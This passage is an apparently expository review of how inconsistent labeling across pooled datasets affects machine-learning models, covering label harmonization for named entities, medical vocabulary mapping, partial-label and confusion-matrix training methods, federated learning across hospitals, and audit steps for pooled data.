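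They looked for conflicts in two ways. First, they trained a model on one dataset, tested it on another with a similar label, and treated a low F1 score as a sign of a possible conflict. A low score can be misleading, because a model may also do badly on unfamiliar writing. Second, they searched for names that were labeled differently in different datasets, which is more direct evidence. Experts then examined the conflicts and split the ambiguous labels into separate types with descriptive names. For example, most datasets label only explicit names like "Jack Smith" as people, but one also labels pronouns and phrases like "a hunter". The experts renamed that dataset's label "general mention of person". The final scheme had more than 400 types.

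Splitting a label takes little work here because its meaning differs from one dataset to another. If every annotator of a dataset followed the same rule, renaming the label once corrects it throughout that dataset, and nobody has to reread the sentences. Renaming would not help with DNRTI's "Tool", where the two meanings are mixed within one dataset. Splitting also loses some of the benefit of pooling, since examples under two different names no longer count as examples of the same thing.

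Yang and colleagues also cut their 1.4 million training examples to about 52,000 varied ones, and randomly changed which labels appeared in the model's instructions so that it couldn't memorize a dataset's label list. They measured each step's contribution by leaving it out. The table shows F1 scores on 14 datasets that the model had not trained on.

| Version | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
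| Complete method | 69.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| Original labels | 62.4 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Dataset names instead of new labels | 60.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| No reduction of the data | 66.2 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| None of the three steps | 50.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 |

Standardizing the labels raised scores by 4.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for reducing the data. Most of the gain from standardizing was in English. Telling the model which dataset each example came from, instead of clarifying the labels, did worse than leaving the original labels alone. This makes sense when the test uses new datasets, because a model that has learned "LOC as used in dataset 12" has no rule to apply to dataset 55.

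Some of the 4.6 points may come from clearer label names in the test questions rather than better training. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had never trained on Yang and colleagues' collection, but its score fell by 6.0 points when they gave it the test datasets' original label names instead of the new ones. A model can infer more from a label such as "item description" than from an abbreviation.

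Harmonizing the training data also can't teach a model the conventions of a new dataset. Yang and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors were reasonable answers that broke a test set's particular rules. They suspect that scores on these test sets may therefore soon reach a ceiling.

### Letting software decide

Having experts map labels is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ESNERA*, merged the labels of three Chinese text datasets when a score combining two measures exceeded a threshold. The first measure uses a language model to compare the typical contexts in which the labeled names appear. For the second, they trained a model on one dataset, ran it on another and calculated how often each label it assigned coincided with each of the annotators' labels. If the model marks 100 names as "address" and annotators had labeled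 70 of those as political places, this measure is 0.7 for that pair of labels.

The software merged 15 labels, compared with 11 for experts, and F1 on the largest dataset fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. The researchers had chosen the threshold to keep the loss below 2%, so a small loss was guaranteed. But F1 for the "product" label fell from 0.58 to 0.34 after the software put books, films and games into it, probably because the largest dataset has a separate label for works of art. Only 35 test examples were products, so the size of this drop is uncertain and it had little effect on the overall score.

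Merging helped more where data were scarce. On a set of 823 annotated sentences from financial reports, F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.77 with either the automatic or a manual mapping. The "product" label improved here, from 0.52 to 0.59, so a merge that hurts one use can help another.

The two similarity measures can also give counterintuitive results. When compared by context, "government" in one dataset closely resembled "organization name" in another (0.81), but "organization" did not (0.04). Zhang and colleagues concluded that similar meaning alone does not justify merging labels.

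Many groups now give the whole job to language models. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) audited a system of this kind that they had built to combine two collections of brain scans from people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. One file has a "Dx" column of diagnosis codes, but nothing records whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. A model can easily produce a plausible mapping for such a column without any evidence.

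The auditors gave two small language models, Gemma4-12B and Qwen3-4B, 230 decisions about files, columns and codes. For each, the model proposed a label and chose whether to accept the mapping, repair it, abstain or pass it to a person. The auditors compared both with reference answers. They ran every case twice, first hiding and then showing the mapping from an earlier step that the model was supposed to check.

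| Model | Earlier proposal | Agreement on the label | Agreement on the action | Tried to commit without sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | Hidden | 86% | 41% | 38% |
| Gemma4 | Shown | 87% | 83% | 19% |
| Qwen3 | Hidden | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | Shown | 73% | 37% | 35% |

Gemma4's rate of unjustified commitments halved and Qwen3's rose, but a developer who looked only at label agreement would think that the two Gemma4 versions were equally good and that Qwen3 had improved. Some of the jump in Gemma4's action score comes from the test's design, because a model can't respond to faults in a proposal it can't see.

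Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also showed that a high score doesn't prove that a system uses the evidence. They created pairs of cases that differed in one decisive fact. A program that repeated its first answer got every original case right but never got both halves of a pair right. They didn't run the two language models on these pairs, so the result helps with designing tests for harmonizers but doesn't show how well those models respond to evidence.

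Some errors don't show up in any measure of label agreement. When the researchers shuffled half of the rows that connect patients' records to their scans, the AUROC of a schizophrenia classifier fell by 0.13 in one collection and 0.26 in the other. Reversing all the diagnosis codes in a collection and retraining the classifier left its AUROC unchanged, because a classifier can separate two groups whichever one is coded as 1. A developer working with only one collection therefore wouldn't notice that its codes were reversed. If the developer then pooled it with a correctly coded collection, the same brain pattern would be labeled "schizophrenia" in one and "healthy" in the other.

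The auditors' own rules generated the reference answers, so a model that agrees with them is consistent with those rules but not necessarily correct. The audit also covered only two collections and ran each model once, and stronger models may do better. But even a stronger model might infer the meaning of "Dx" from a neighboring column of antipsychotic doses, and though it would probably be right, a developer would still need to know that it was an inference. The auditors' system therefore marks each fact as observed, documented or inferred, and blocks a mapping that lacks the required evidence.

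Blocking also has a drawback. The system blocked Gemma4's mapping of the diagnosis column in one collection, which removed all 157 of that collection's patients from the analysis, even though the mapping agreed with the label in use for every patient.

### Discarding the cases in dispute

Another way to handle doubt is to keep only the labels on which two labelers agree. In *ORACLE-CT*, Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) needed labels for 2,000 abdominal CT scans from Duke University's hospitals to test a model trained on another dataset, MERLIN. Two language models, MedGemma and Qwen, independently read each radiology report and mapped it to MERLIN's findings. If the models agreed that a finding was present or absent, the researchers used that as the label. If the models disagreed, or the report gave too little information, the researchers marked the finding as unknown for that patient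 and did not score it.

Discarding reports on which two language models disagree avoids inventing labels, and is better than counting unmentioned findings as negative. But the language models are most likely to disagree about vague reports, which radiologists often write when a scan is unclear. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are clear and 200 are borderline, and that a diagnostic model is right on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy is 88%. If the rule discards 150 of the borderline cases, where a doctor would most want help, the measured accuracy rises to about 93% without any change to the diagnostic model.

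The rule can also raise a condition's apparent prevalence, and with it scores that depend on prevalence, such as F1. This happens when radiologists mention a finding whenever they see it but often don't mention its absence, because the discarded cases are then mostly negatives. If one hospital's radiologists list normal findings and another's don't, the rule makes label rates differ between the hospitals, and a pooled model could use that difference as a source shortcut.

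When both models agree, the label can still be wrong, because they read the same report and can misread it the same way. The label also describes the report rather than the image.

The effect on Dahal and colleagues' main conclusion is probably smaller. They compared versions of a model on the same retained cases to test whether it does better when it looks for each disease only in the relevant organs. Restricting the search this way raised one version's AUROC from 0.802 to 0.835 on ten findings in the Duke data. If the discarding rule inflates either number, it inflates both, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than the numbers themselves.

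Dahal and colleagues also dropped whole labels. Duke's labels covered 27 of MERLIN's 30 findings. For AMOS, a public dataset, they could match only 10 without ambiguity, so the three-way comparison does not cover the other 20.

Teams that need to keep all their cases resolve labeling disagreements instead of dropping the disputed cases. *Scalable Infrastructure Supporting Reproducible Nationwide Healthcare Data Analysis toward FAIR Stewardship* reports that, for Korea's national insurance claims, at least two healthcare experts map each code independently and a third party decides when they disagree. This is practical for a list of codes, which needs mapping only once, but much less practical for millions of patient reports.

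### Hospital codes and shared vocabularies

Hospitals record diagnoses in different coding systems, and a single hospital's records may switch systems partway through. US hospitals, for example, switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM billing codes in October 2015. The research network OHDSI maintains a common format for health records, the OMOP Common Data Model, and maps diagnosis codes from many systems to one clinical vocabulary, SNOMED CT.

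In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018) applied nine published definitions of conditions such as heart failure and appendicitis, each a list of billing codes, to the records of a New York hospital system with over 5 million patients. They then translated both the records and the definitions into SNOMED CT and checked whether the definitions still selected the same patients.

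When experts translated the definitions by hand, the errors amounted to at most 0.26% of the patients in the correct group. Automatic translation produced errors of up to about 10%, except for rheumatoid arthritis, where an algorithm that included every subcategory of the translated terms added 25,151 wrong patients to a group of 9,793. Translating a definition by hand took between an hour and two days.

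The remaining errors came from merges. For example, two billing codes for attention deficit disorder map to a single SNOMED CT code. The original definition included one and excluded the other, so the translated definition must include both or neither. Diabetic coma has one SNOMED CT code whether the diabetes is type 1 or type 2, so those patients can't be separated after translation. OHDSI keeps the original codes next to the translated ones, so a developer can undo such a merge.

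The system also merges codes by mapping any code without an exact equivalent to a more generic one, as Vanderbilt HIPLab's *Mapping of Concepts* explains. Other codes have no mapping. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* reports that, in a conversion of UK health records, only 62.5% of the drug codes in use had a mapping, but those codes covered 92.7% of the prescriptions and other drug entries. For types of laboratory result, mappings covered only 54% of the entries. Local codes are the hardest to map because they are often ambiguous, according to *Transforming Estonian health data to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership*.

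Definitions by exclusion are also hard to translate. In *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, researchers could express 257 of 276 older disease definitions as a single SNOMED CT concept with its subcategories. The failures included categories like "other hemolytic anemia", whose meaning depends on which anemias the old system had already listed. Only 135 of the 257 matched the original definition with an F1 above 0.9.

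A vocabulary can cover more codes by being less precise. In *Lost in transformation*, Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026) mapped 585 kidney-related billing codes to several research vocabularies and had three kidney specialists rate how well each mapping kept the original meaning. Phecodes, which are broad groups designed for genetic studies, covered 95% of the codes, but the specialists rated 39% of the mappings poor and 22% good, so a developer who uses Phecodes mixes different diseases. SNOMED CT covered only 35% of the codes, so a developer who uses it loses most of them, but the specialists rated 99% of its mappings good.

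Phecodes that combined ten or more billing codes had the lowest share of good ratings, 6%, but the link between the number of codes combined and the quality rating became uncertain once the researchers accounted for codes that shared a target. Some one-to-one mappings were also poor because the target was broader than the original diagnosis. SNOMED CT's low coverage partly reflects the mapping table, which came from a US government library. OHDSI starts from similar tables but pays a contractor to extend and correct them.

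Mappings also go out of date. Dymshyts (2024) checked a shared library of 599 patient definitions against later releases of the OHDSI vocabulary and found that 343 had at least one relevant change, such as a code that moved to a different target. Hardin (2025) found that the resulting groups of patients generally stayed stable despite such changes, but a few shifted a lot, especially for menstrual bleeding, where SNOMED CT had reorganized its categories. If a developer pools data from two hospitals that were mapped with different releases, a difference between the releases can look like a difference between the hospitals.

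Even a perfect translation preserves whatever rule each hospital used to assign the code. The hospitals in Rhee and colleagues' comparison differed widely in how readily they billed for sepsis. If their sepsis codes all mapped correctly to the same SNOMED CT concept, the pooled labels would still be as inconsistent as before. Hripcsak and colleagues make a related point when they compare their error of 0.26% with the estimated 14% of diagnosis codes that are wrong in the original records.

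Some labels, such as length of stay, aren't codes. *AutoMap* (2022) tested ways of moving a prediction model from intensive care units in the US Midwest, which used the older billing codes, to units in the South, which used the newer ones. Adapting the Midwestern model to the southern data worked better than training directly on the southern data for predicting death, but worse for predicting length of stay (F1 of 0.39 versus 0.43). The researchers suggest that hospitals may follow different rules about when a patient leaves intensive care, and mapping diagnosis codes would not change those rules.

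## Can a model be trained on the labels as they are?

Developers can also keep every label as its source recorded it and change how the model learns from it. The simplest method skips labels that a source never provided. The most ambitious method estimates how each source assigns labels given a patient's true state.

### Skipping the labels a source doesn't provide

One hospital may label fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts while another labels only pneumonia, so the pooled table has many blanks. Suppose a model correctly gives a pneumonia patient from the first hospital a pneumonia probability of 0.9. If the developer has filled the blank pneumonia label with 0, the log loss is 2.3, and training pushes the probability down.

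A partial-label loss leaves the blanks out. Schutera, Rettenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for the frugal labeler*, use this form for image outlines:

loss for a case = Σ m_c × (loss for label c) / Σ m_c, summed over the labels c,

where m_c is 1 if the source labeled c and 0 if it didn't. If the loss is 0.2 for fluid and 0.4 for the heart, the result is 0.3 whatever the model predicts for pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues trained their chest X-ray models on the available labels in the same way.

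When classes exclude each other, a label for one class rules out the others, even those that weren't annotated. Schutera and colleagues use this with images of fish hearts, where each pixel belongs to at most one chamber. If annotators marked a pixel as ventricle but never labeled the atrium in that image, the pixel still can't be atrium, so the team added a penalty for predicting atrium there.

In *Learning A Unified Named Entity Tagger From Multiple Partially Annotated Corpora*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2019) measured how much missing labels matter for text. They trained on five biomedical datasets whose annotators had each marked only some kinds of term, such as genes or chemicals, and recorded every other word as "not a name". They tested on a new dataset whose annotators had marked both chemicals and diseases.

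| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the datasets as they are | 93.7 | 27.6 | 42.7 |
| Separate output for each dataset, combined by a fixed rule | 64.4 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Reward every labeling that fits the partial labels | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| Stop penalizing types that the dataset didn't label | 84.1 | 65.7 | 73.8 |

The model trained on simply merged data found barely a quarter of the terms, because training had penalized it for marking diseases in texts where annotators had looked only for chemicals. Rewarding every possible alternative made the model mark too much, and removing the penalty worked better on this dataset. Removing the penalty also gave the highest F1 on two of the three other test sets, and the two methods were about equal on the third.

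Huang and colleagues point out that their method doesn't handle mismatched guidelines, as when one dataset marks only for-profit companies as organizations and another marks all formal groups. A partial-label loss accounts for missing labels but doesn't resolve conflicting ones. In the two-hospital example, where A uses a cut-off of 0.4 and B uses 0.6, both hospitals label every case, so the loss has no missing labels to skip and the model still outputs 0.7 between the cut-offs.

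### One network with separate outputs

When sources contradict each other, a developer can give each one its own output layer on top of a shared network, as Cohen and colleagues did with their 90 outputs. In the two-hospital example, the shared network could learn severity while A's output layer learned the 0.4 cut-off and B's learned the 0.6 cut-off. The model would then make two predictions for every patient.

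Separate outputs also suit federated training, which hospitals use when privacy rules stop them from sharing records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the model's weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. When hospitals label different findings, the server can average only the shared layers, and each hospital keeps its own output layer.

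Tayebi Arasteh, Isfort and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative training of medical artificial intelligence models with non-uniform labels*, tested whether institutions with different labels can train a shared network. They used 695,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, chose five labels for each institution, and compared the shared network with a network that each institution trained alone.

| Dataset | Training images | AUROC, trained alone | AUROC, shared network |
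|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| NIH | about 85,000 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| CheXpert | about 127,000 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| MIMIC-CXR | over 210,000 | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| Aachen University Hospital | about 122,000 | 0.916 | 0.918 |

The gain was statistically significant for VinDr-CXR, MIMIC-CXR and Aachen, though at Aachen it was only 0.002. The smallest dataset gained the most. In a separate test with just VinDr-CXR and Aachen, sharing raised the AUROC on VinDr-CXR from 0.86 to 0.90 with 2,000 training images from that dataset, and from 0.94 to 0.95 with all 15,000. An institution with few labeled images can therefore benefit from images that others have labeled for different purposes.

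The study provides little evidence about conflicting conventions, because the institutions mostly labeled different findings. For example, VinDr-CXR's five labels included an enlarged aorta and pleural thickening, while MIMIC-CXR's included a collapsed lung. The researchers tested each output against its own institution's labels, so an output trained on a poor convention could score as well as one trained on a good one. They didn't report a model that merged the labels the institutions had in common, such as "enlarged heart", so the results don't show whether separate outputs beat merging. They also only simulated federated training, running the whole experiment inside one institution's network.

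### Telling the model the source

A developer can instead give the model the name of the source as an extra input, as Zepf and colleagues did with outlining styles. Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization*, built the source into every stage of a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. At each stage, the network rescales its internal values z and then applies

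γ_s × (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z) + β_s,

where γ_s and β_s are settings that it learns only from source s. It learns all its other weights from every source.

The six sources were clinical trials of three types of the disease, with 390 patients each. The table shows F1, computed over the small cubes that make up a scan.

| Trial | Trained on this trial alone | Trained on all, source hidden | Trained on all, source given |
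|---|---|---|---|
| Relapsing A | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
| Relapsing B | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Secondary progressive A | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| Secondary progressive B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| Primary progressive A | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| Primary progressive B | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

Despite having six times as much data, the model did worse than the single-trial models on five of the six trials when it wasn't told each example's source, but slightly better on all six when it was.

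Differences between scanners probably don't explain this, because each trial used about 80 scanners and the researchers processed all the scans the same way. Experts at one company had made every outline by correcting the output of its software, but the software had changed between trials. The learned settings reflected these changes and were similar for the two relapsing trials and the first secondary progressive trial, which shared a software version, even though the patients had different types of the disease. When the researchers pooled only those three trials, the model did better than the single-trial models, even without information about which trial each scan came from (0.792 to 0.794).

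They also ran a test in which only the labels differed, erasing the smallest lesions from half of one trial's labels. The model trained with information about which half each scan came from could then label scans in either style. It detected small lesions with an F1 of 0.784 in the original style and 0.496 in the other, while its F1 for the outlines overall was about 0.85 in both.

### Estimating how each source labels

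A source's own output predicts what that source would record, which may differ from what the patient has. To estimate the true state as well, a developer can add a confusion matrix for each source. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, trace the idea to a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in the late 1970s. With an image as input, it becomes

P(L = j | X, source s) = Σ A_s(j, t) × P(T = t | X), summed over the possible true states t.

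A_s(j, t) is the chance that source s records label j when the true state is t. For example:

| Recorded label | Hospital A, pneumonia | Hospital A, no pneumonia | Hospital B, pneumonia | Hospital B, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the network gives a patient a 40% chance of pneumonia, the chance of a positive label is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54% at hospital A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% at hospital B. Training compares the figure for the patient's hospital with the label recorded there, then adjusts both the network and that hospital's matrix. For new patients, the developer drops the matrices and uses the network's estimate directly.

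However, other matrices can fit the same labels equally well. Suppose hospital A labels only 10% of patients without pneumonia positive, hospital B labels none of them positive, and the other rates stay the same. If this patient's chance of pneumonia is 55%, the predicted chance of a positive label is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 54% at hospital A and 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% at hospital B, as before. The predictions also stay the same for every other patient if we replace each original probability p with 0.25 + 0.75p. Labels from these hospitals cannot distinguish the two explanations, however many we collect, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model would flag this patient under the second explanation and not the first.

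*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) chooses between such explanations by penalizing the sum of each matrix's diagonal entries, which are the chances of a correct label. This favors the explanation in which the labelers are least reliable. In the example, the diagonals of the two matrices add up to 3.2 under the first explanation and 3.6 under the second, so the penalty selects the first. The paper proves that the method finds the true matrices if the fit is perfect and each diagonal entry of the average matrix is the largest in its row.

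They tested it on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph had one label, from one of four simulated annotators who were right 45% of the time on average. The network reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for ordinary training on the same labels. Without the penalty it still reached 76.3%, so most of the gain came from modeling the annotators separately. In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply once the annotators were so inaccurate that the condition on the average matrix no longer held.

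Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, prove a similar result under different conditions. Each class needs an annotator who almost never confuses it with another class, and at least one case that almost certainly belongs to it. The result also assumes that annotators receive cases at random. That is realistic for an online labeling platform but rarely for hospitals, which label the patients who come to them.

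The formula also assumes that a source's errors depend only on the true state. If the only states in the two-hospital example are pneumonia present and pneumonia absent, no pair of matrices can reproduce the labels, because the hospitals agree on every clear case and disagree on every case between the cut-offs. The matrices could describe both conventions perfectly with three states (mild, borderline and severe), where A labels the last two positive and B only the last. The developer would still have to decide whether borderline patients have the disease.

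*Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (2020) loosens the assumption by estimating a separate matrix for each annotator on each image. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the matrix entries for each pixel's true class. The method still assumes that each image has one true outline.

### What the labels can't settle

None of these methods can show which convention is right or separate a difference in convention from a difference in patients. Suppose one hospital labels 20% of patients with a certain faint shadow as having pneumonia and another labels 10%. Separate outputs and source settings reproduce both rates without explaining the gap. The confusion matrix method assumes the same P(T | X) for every source, so it attributes the whole gap to labeling. If the gap exists because the second hospital's patients are healthier, the "corrected"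 model will overestimate their risk.

Cases labeled under both conventions would help. If the first hospital's radiologists reread 200 of the second hospital's shadows, they should label about 40 positive if the hospitals' conventions differ and about 20 if only the patients differ. The developer would then know how the conventions differ, but would need an outside reference, such as a biopsy or later follow-up, to know which is closer to the truth.

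### Training when nobody sees the pooled data

Federated training makes such checks harder, since no one can look at the records side by side. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, partly solved this problem for 8,104 heart CT scans from eight German hospitals. Doctors had marked points on the scans of patients due to receive an artificial aortic valve. Although the hospitals couldn't share the scans, they could share the positions of these points.

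The researchers aligned the valve points of different patients and compared where the remaining points lay. Anatomy varies little from person to person, so the patterns should have been similar. They differed because the codes for the upper and lower points of the membranous septum, part of the heart wall, had been swapped in some of the data. A model trained on those labels would have learned to reverse the two points for some patients.

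This check misses errors that leave the geometry plausible, and it doesn't work for labels without a position, such as "pneumonia". To detect smaller differences in labeling habits, Tölle and colleagues asked annotators from the hospitals to mark the same 20 scans from a public dataset, which gave them cases labeled under every hospital's convention without moving any hospital's patient data. On average, an annotator's points were 2.6 mm from the group's mean position. Some hospitals differed systematically, even though everyone had received the same written protocol.

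Differences between annotations can also limit the benefit of adding hospitals. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained models to outline three lung abnormalities at six German university hospitals. Radiological readers outlined the abnormalities by hand at three hospitals and corrected software drafts at the other three. The corrected drafts contained more separate fragments than the hand-drawn outlines.

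Bujotzek and colleagues found that adding hospitals did not necessarily improve the model. Averaging the federated model's predictions with those of the hospital's own model ranked best overall on four measures, both among all six hospitals and among the three that outlined by hand. Hospitals whose own models were poor tended to gain the most. All these scores compare predictions with each hospital's own outlines, so the local model may help partly because it has learned the local outlining style.

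### Which output should a new hospital use?

A model with a separate output for each hospital has no output for a hospital that supplied no training data. Averaging the existing outputs would bring back the blended rule they were meant to avoid.

Zhangli, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Inconsistent Semantics in Multi-Dataset Image Segmentation*, automate the choice for everyday photographs. Their model learns a setting for each training dataset. A user lists the classes they want, and software runs the model with the settings of the datasets whose class names match most closely. This suits datasets that divide a scene differently, for instance into whole people or into faces and clothes. It wouldn't help a hospital that asks for "pneumonia", because several sources use that name for different things.

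A hospital could instead label a small random sample of patients by its own rules and compare those labels with each output. In the two-hospital example, if the new hospital uses B's cut-off of 0.6, A's output will differ from its labels for about 10 of 50 patients and B's for none. If its cut-off is 0.5, each output will differ for about 5, so neither matches its rules.

In that case the hospital could adapt the model. Nichyporuk and colleagues tried this on a third trial with a model trained on two others. The F1 was 0.763 with the settings for one training trial and 0.806 with the settings for the other. They then learned new settings from ten labeled scans of the third trial and left the rest of the network unchanged, which raised the F1 to 0.834. They also kept 100 labeled scans for validation, so a hospital would probably need more than ten.

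Cohen and colleagues object that local retraining teaches a model the hospital's biases, and that objection applies here too. Nichyporuk and colleagues reply, in effect, that some annotation bias is unavoidable and that a useful model should produce the labels its users need. In their example, one hospital counts lesions and another measures their volume, so the two have good reason to outline lesions differently.

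The F1 scores can't settle this dispute, because the rise to 0.834 only shows closer agreement with the third trial's labels, which both sides would expect. The answer depends on whether the label has a true value that someone could check. The edge of a multiple sclerosis lesion fades gradually into healthy tissue, so any border is partly a choice, and learning the local choice does no obvious harm. Sepsis is different. A model adapted to claims from the lowest-billing hospital in Rhee and colleagues' comparison would score better against those claims by learning to miss nearly all sepsis patients.

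Even critics of adaptation find it hard to avoid local labels altogether. A threshold that works for one dataset may be wrong for another, so Cohen and colleagues set each model's threshold using the labels of the dataset they were testing it on. They did this to keep poor calibration from affecting the comparison, but in the two-hospital example the threshold alone determines which hospital's rule a model follows.

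Their objection is to local labels, so a hospital could still adapt a model to its own scanners and patients using cases whose true state it has established by biopsy or follow-up. Such cases are scarce and tend to come from sicker patients, since doctors rarely biopsy people who seem well. The hospital would have to correct for this selection bias.

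## How can pooled training data be audited?

An auditor can look for inconsistent labeling by examining the records, the mistakes of models trained on them, and how people from each source label the same cases. The table lists the steps roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The first two need little more than a spreadsheet and some correspondence, and they often show which later steps are worth paying for.

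| Step | What it needs | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Count labels by source | The original files, with a source column | A label that comes almost entirely from one source, or rates that differ several-fold |
| Collect each source's labeling rule | Guidelines with dates, or people who remember them | Different wording, a change partway through, or no written rule |
| Run the Schulers' six checks | Records of where cases came from, and a model's predictions | A model that scores little better than one given only the source, or much worse within sources |
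| Test each source's model on the other source | Enough labeled cases at each source to train a model | Errors that lean in opposite directions |
| Have every source label the same cases | Roughly 100 to 300 cases, and labelers from each source | Positive rates that differ by more than chance |
| Check the links, if records were joined | Match scores, unlinked records and, for hand review, names | Link rates that differ between groups, or predictions that change with the threshold |

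### Counting labels and collecting rules

An audit starts with a table of provenance, the recorded facts about where a case came from, such as the hospital, scanner and date. In the simplest version, each row is a source and each column a label, with a separate column for blanks. This invented example covers 10,000 patients from each of three hospitals.

| Source | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Blank |
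|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 9,100 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Hospital C | 400 | 0 | 9,600 |

The ninefold gap between A and B could come from differences in their patients or their labeling conventions, so it needs further checks. Hospital C is a clearer problem, because its staff recorded pneumonia only when they found it. If the developer drops the blanks, every remaining patient from C is positive, and a model can classify them all correctly by recognizing the hospital. If the developer fills the blanks with "no", C's rate becomes an unremarkable 4%, although nobody there ever ruled pneumonia out. The table should therefore be made from the original, uncleaned files.

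*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* recommends that curators publish such a table for every recorded variable, since users may later choose any of them as a label. It also recommends that each source supply comparable numbers of cases and healthy controls. The mouse collection it examined came from three scanners, but the records don't show which one produced each scan, so no audit could test for scanner effects. When such fields are missing, the Schulers advise researchers to report the gap and to claim only that a model works on new samples from the same contributors.

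The auditor then needs the exact wording of each source's labeling rule, because two sources can use different rules under one name. Researchers grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and usually count grade 2 or above as disease. *Differences in descriptions of Kellgren and Lawrence grades of knee osteoarthritis* (Schiphof, Boers and Bierma-Zeinstra, 2008) compares the wording in 18 publications from population studies that all cited the original scale, and finds five versions. Grade 2 means definite osteophytes (bony spurs) and possible narrowing of the joint space in the original, but a definite osteophyte and an unimpaired joint space in another version.

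Auditors also need to know when each labeling rule was in effect. Two long-running studies, in Framingham and Chingford, published more than one version of the scale. The readers may have graded the same way throughout even though the published description changed, but an auditor would have to ask them. A simple test is to plot each source's share of positive labels by month. A jump when the rule changed, with no change in patients or equipment, suggests that the new rule altered the labels.

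Small differences in diagnostic cut-offs also matter. The review *The prevalence of hip osteoarthritis* lists three cut-offs for the width of the hip's joint space, each applied to 5,839 people. Counting a space of 1.5 mm or less as disease gives a prevalence of 3.0%, while 2 mm gives 9.4% and 2.5 mm gives 28.2%. The prevalence in two files with a column named "hip osteoarthritis" could therefore differ ninefold because their cut-offs differ by 1 mm.

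*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for writing such rules down. One part records who owns the guideline, how they number its versions and how they tell annotators about changes. Another sets out what annotators should do in standard cases, difficult cases and cases they should exclude. The template was developed for camera systems in cars, where a difficult case might be the reflection of a pedestrian. Many existing datasets have no such document. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* reports limited logging as a recurring problem, so an auditor may have to reconstruct the rule by interviewing annotators.

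If a language model mapped the labels, the auditor should also check that its output is complete. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues required two models to state whether they agreed with an earlier mapping. All 230 responses from each model were in a valid data format, but 23 of Gemma4's and 77 of Qwen3's omitted the statement. Counting an omission as agreement would hide the cases that most need human review.

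### The Schulers' six checks

A provenance table shows whether a model could predict the label from the source. The Schulers' six checks help an auditor judge whether a particular model's score and mistakes could have come from predicting labels that way. None of the checks is new, but the Schulers' contribution is to put them in order and state what each one can't establish.

The audit begins by measuring how closely labels follow sources. One measure is entropy, the uncertainty about a label in bits:

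H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels,

where p is the share of cases with each label. In a pool with equal numbers of mutant and control mice, the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing which study a mouse came from reduced it to 0.41 bits. For the 16 gene labels, it fell from 3.86 bits to 1.21.

A small reduction in entropy doesn't rule out a problem. In the earlier example of two equally sized hospitals where 40% and 10% of patients are positive, knowing the hospital reduces the entropy from 0.81 to 0.72 bits, yet that knowledge alone is enough for a pooled AUROC of 0.70. The Schulers don't set a threshold for when the overlap is too strong to ignore.

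The next check is a baseline, a simple model that predicts the label from metadata alone. An auditor compares its score with that of the model trained on the images. For the gene labels, a baseline given each mouse's study, strain, sex, stage of life, treatment and number of mutated gene copies was 72.0% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the network. Guessing among 16 labels would be right about 6% of the time, so the baseline is a much more demanding comparison. The auditor has to leave out any field that restates the label. To separate mutants from controls, the Schulers used only the name of the study, because the number of mutated copies shows which mice are mutants.

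A weak baseline doesn't prove that the real model uses the evidence. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, therefore also tests this directly by swapping the evidence between items and checking whether the outputs change. In an artificial version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the metadata score was only moderate (0.643), but swapping the evidence had no effect on the outputs.

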